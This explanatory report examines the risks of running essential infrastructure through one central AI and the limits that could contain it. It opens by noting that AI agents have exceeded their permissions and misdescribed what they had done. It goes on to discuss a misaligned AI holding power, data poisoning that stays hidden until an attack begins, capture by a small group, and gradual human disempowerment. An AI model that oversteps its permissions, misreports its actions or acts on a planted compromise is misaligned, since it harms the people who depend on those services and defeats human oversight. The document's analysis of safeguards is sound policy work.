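AI companies have already reported agents that exceeded their permissions and misdescribed what they had done. These reports support the early steps of the scenario, but keeping power against a whole country's opposition would be much harder. The AI would need to keep power stations fuelled and repaired without people's cooperation. The danger would depend on the AI's access and authority as well as its intelligence. A model that can only adjust power plants within fixed limits could do far less harm than the same model with permission to buy equipment and rewrite its own software.

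### An outside attacker

An attacker could turn a well-designed AI against the people who depend on it. The attacker might steal the password of an engineer who updates the system, or plant false examples in its training data, a method called data poisoning. ARI warns that a compromised system may appear to work well until the attack begins. At a time of their choosing, the attacker could then make the AI send harmful instructions to power stations, pumps and railway signals, and lock out the engineers who could reverse them. The equipment would carry out the instructions because they come from the usual source.

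With independent operators, an attacker would have to break into many systems instead of one. This protection is weaker if the operators make the same security mistakes. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should not have been connected to the internet.

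As with accidental failures, a central provider might suffer fewer successful attacks than many small operators, but the worst attack could do far more damage. Attackers already use AI to write scripts for breaking into industrial controllers, according to a US government advisory described in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

### Capture by a small group

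A central AI might work perfectly but obey the wrong people. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger in armed forces. Soldiers normally obey orders, but they can question orders that make no sense, delay reckless ones or refuse plainly illegal ones. A general who attempts a coup therefore needs many people to cooperate.

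Automation removes these people from the bottom up. One pilot can already direct several drones, replacing pilots who might have refused an order. Another AI could direct several groups of drones, and so on, until a single person commands the whole force. Torges argues that the risk rises well before this point, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

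A central AI could also make it easier for a small group to abuse its control of infrastructure. Suppose a government gives a small emergency committee the power to ration electricity and fuel. After the emergency, the committee keeps this power and orders the AI to cut supplies to cities where the opposition is strong. Today, the committee would need the help of control-room staff, depot managers and drivers, some of whom would refuse or alert journalists. If an AI carried out every authorised instruction, they would not have the chance to do so.

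Civilian services are in some ways harder to capture than armies. Courts and elected bodies supervise them, and people without electricity can still protest. A group that controlled the power supply but not the police or army might not keep it for long. But soldiers are trained to recognise illegal orders, while a control-room operator may not know why a committee wants to disconnect a city.

An AI could also refuse illegal orders, perhaps more consistently than frightened staff would. But someone would have to set the rules for what it refuses, and whoever could change those rules could remove the protection. If every region used the same model, one change would remove the protection everywhere.

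### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without an accident, an attack or a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the influence people have through voting and consumer choice, and that it is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

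In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments would raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would lose less by neglecting workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

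Security forces made up of machines could not refuse to fire on a crowd, and governments could use better surveillance to stop protests before they started. Laws might become so complicated that people needed AI to understand them. People might still vote, but their representatives would rely on AI to determine which laws to pass and how to write them.

Problems in one part of society could spread to others. A government might try to protect jobs, for example, but companies that gained from replacing workers could use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Employers might also stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make it harder to keep people in those jobs even if the AI performed worse than expected.

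Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide much, and an extreme one, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses use these more profitably. The researchers consider a permanent loss of influence a catastrophe in both cases, and say that nobody has a convincing plan to stop it.

When Chile's truck owners went on strike in 1972, they could cut off the country's supplies because nobody else could move the goods. A government with self-driving trucks and a central AI could have ignored them. Whether that would have been good depends on one's view of the strike, but the same change would also weaken workers resisting a dictator.

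The comparison with oil states suggests, but does not prove, that governments will neglect people whose taxes they no longer need. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for generally assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. A long pause in progress or a political backlash would give people time to change course.

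Gradual disempowerment does not require a central AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition causes much of it, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Splitting one system among ten suppliers would not remove that pressure and might increase it. A single authority could in principle order everyone to keep people involved, and Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve this kind of coordination problem. But a single authority would also be easier to capture. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore recommend opposite arrangements, depending on whether they worry more about competition or capture.

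### From outage to permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a worldwide failure of infrastructure would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to human extinction, the permanent loss of the means to rebuild civilisation, or people's permanent loss of influence over their future. An account of such a catastrophe must therefore explain both how the infrastructure would fail and why people could never restore it or why they would never regain control afterwards.

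They separate the probabilities as follows. Let c be the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI, r the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens, and g the chance that one of those outcomes comes about without such a catastrophe. The total chance of an existential outcome is

c(1 − r) + g.

Suppose, as an invented example, that c is 2%, r is 99% and g is 0.1%. The risk through catastrophe is then 0.02%, and the total risk is 0.12%. Most of the risk comes from gradual change, although a dramatic failure is much more likely. If r falls to 90%, the risk through catastrophe rises to 0.2% and the total to 0.3%. The ability to recover can therefore matter as much as preventing failures.

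The chance of recovery, r, can also be misleading by itself. Suppose that 99 of 100 possible catastrophes are recoverable, and a new safeguard prevents 90 of those. Ten remain, one of them unrecoverable, so r has fallen from 99% to 90% even though the country is safer. Governments need to track both how many catastrophes could happen and how many of them would be unrecoverable.

Past disasters give some reason to expect recovery. Spain restored its electricity within a day of the 2025 blackout. China's famine killed millions of people, but the government survived and changed its policy, and the country grew enough food again. These examples can't rule out a worse disaster, because in both cases the people, skills and equipment needed for recovery still existed. Spain also had neighbours with working grids.

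A central AI could reduce those resources long before it failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which small disruptions gradually weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. For infrastructure, this might mean that training schools close, manual controls become obsolete and stocks of spare parts shrink. If communications then failed along with the power, engineers might have the right equipment but no way to organise its delivery. Even so, people in unaffected places could rebuild over many years, so anyone who claims that the collapse would be permanent has to explain what would stop them.

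Switching off the AI might not end the crisis. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Other programs may already have acted on the AI's instructions, and hospitals may depend on it for supplies. A government with the legal right to switch it off might still hesitate because it had no other way to run the services. If people lost influence gradually, regaining it would depend in practice on whether they could take back the work they had handed over.

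### Limits on a central system

Governments could limit a central AI in several ways, and each works better against some routes than others. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each limit would be.

| Limit | Honest error | Misaligned system | Outside attacker | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suppliers | Some use | Some use | Some use | Little use if one government commands them all |
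| Authority split between several parties | Little use if all accept the same wrong goal | Useful for major actions | Useful if the parties use separate security systems | Very useful |
| Human fallback | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Useful if staff can refuse orders |
| Contestable decisions | Very useful | Useful if there is independent evidence | Usually too slow | Useful if courts are independent |
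| Right to exit | Very useful | Useful | Useful if the links can be cut | Useful if the group cannot block it |

A country could easily require separate suppliers, but their systems would be less independent than one would expect from the number of suppliers, because different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. The country would also pay for several systems and lose some of the coordination that justified a central AI.

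#### Splitting authority

Torges looks to nuclear weapons for ways to divide authority, because a few people have controlled them for decades. Nuclear states authenticate orders so that a weapon responds only to genuine ones, and they limit how much of the force anyone can reach through a single compromised part. They also check the orders themselves, for instance by requiring more than one person to approve them.

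Leaders have good reason to adopt the first two protections, which protect their own control from hackers and faulty machines. They often resist checks on their orders, because these restrict what they can do. Powerful people are therefore least likely to accept the protection that matters most against capture, so a country would probably have to introduce it before anyone had gained control of the central system.

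Suppose two officials must approve any order to disconnect a city, and each has a 1% chance of approving an illegitimate one. If they judge independently, both will approve it one time in 10,000. But if each official is unreachable 2% of the time, the system won't be able to get a legitimate order approved in about 4% of emergencies. Deputies would make this less common, but they would also give an attacker more people to deceive.

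Nuclear states have used such safeguards for decades without a known unauthorised launch, which is encouraging but not a controlled test. The comparison with infrastructure is also limited, because nuclear weapons are meant to stay unused, whereas a grid has to adjust its power plants every few minutes. Joint approval would suit rare decisions, such as changing the AI's goals or cutting off a whole district, but would be far too slow for these routine adjustments.

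#### People who can take over

Human fallback means keeping enough trained people and manual equipment to run essential services without the AI. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security...* (2026). These were self-assessments, and a realistic exercise might give a lower figure. Australia's cyber agency has told operators to be ready to isolate their systems for three months, according to *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* (iTnews).

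Skills can disappear while a service still depends on them. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that few people learn now but many American government systems still use. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments running.

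Price proposes a reserve of workers for essential jobs, with programmes to train them and preserve their knowledge. A mistaken forecast about AI could otherwise create a shortage, because students avoid jobs they expect to vanish and employers stop training people for them. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, advice that Price considers premature ten years later.

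A reserve of 1,000 grid operators at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about 2–3% of the $3 billion to $5 billion that Cicala estimated American grids saved each year through market dispatch. Keeping the operators experienced may be harder than paying them. Operators who never run the grid would need regular practice, and letting them run it for part of the year would give up some of the AI's savings.

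The people overseeing the AI would also need time to think, and keeping them on staff does little good if the AI works faster than they can follow. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an American missile attack and correctly judged it to be false. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that he had one alarm to assess and knew the system was new and untested. An officer facing dozens of high-confidence AI alerts at once might have approved them without much thought.

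#### Appeals and the right to leave

A decision is contestable if somebody outside the system can examine and change it. A district that repeatedly lost power could demand the records, show that the AI had undercounted its patients, and get the rule corrected. This would work against unintended errors because the people harmed by a mistake often notice it first. An appeal would be too slow to stop a power cut that takes seconds, but it could prevent the next one. Appeals would also require staff and cause delays, and well-organised districts might win more of them than poor ones.

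A right to exit would let a region or hospital run its own services if the central AI served it badly. Others would see it leave and could compare its results with their own. American power grids are a partial test of this idea, since utilities can change grid operators. FirstEnergy moved its Ohio power lines from the Midwestern operator to PJM in 2011, but the move took years of planning and regulatory approval, and the lines were still under a central dispatcher afterwards.

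If the regions with the cheapest electricity left the system, the rest would pay more for power, and some of them might then want to leave too. A legal right to leave would be almost useless to a hospital that had dismissed its purchasing staff and sold its servers. To keep exit practical, the government would have to require local equipment and skills from the start, which would reduce the savings from centralisation.

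### What the rules require

Current policies mostly regulate individual systems and operators. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate released *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with the NSA, the American intelligence agency (NSA, 2025). This international guidance is for organisations that use AI to run physical equipment. The risks it covers include drift, in which an AI's model of an industrial process becomes less accurate over time, and AI bypassing established safety procedures.

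Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance as four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, consider carefully where to use it, test and audit it continuously, and build in safety measures such as human oversight and incident plans. This is sensible advice for a single plant, but every plant in a country could follow it and still buy the same model.

In a resilience agenda published by the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues call for action while changing course is still affordable. They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Their case for acting early is strong for trained staff and manual controls, which are much easier to keep than to rebuild. It is weaker for detailed technical rules, because a rule that suits today's models may be useless in three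 years.

Other proposals would strengthen security across a whole industry. ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, so that one agency can coordinate its protection and set security standards. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on discussions with nearly 70 people. It wants Congress and the administration to make keeping services running a central aim of AI security policy. Both proposals would help against attackers, but better security does little to stop a small group that already has legal control of the system.

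The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes legal duties on suppliers of high-risk AI. This category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage the risks, make the system keep records, and design it so that people can override or stop it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. On either timetable, it is too early to know whether they prevent serious failures.

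The category covers only safety components, which protect people or equipment, so a program that just chooses the cheapest power plants may fall outside it. The Act also sets no limit on how many services can depend on one model.

It also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them, but excludes critical infrastructure. A person refused a loan could ask what role the AI had played, while a household that lost its electricity would have to rely on other laws.
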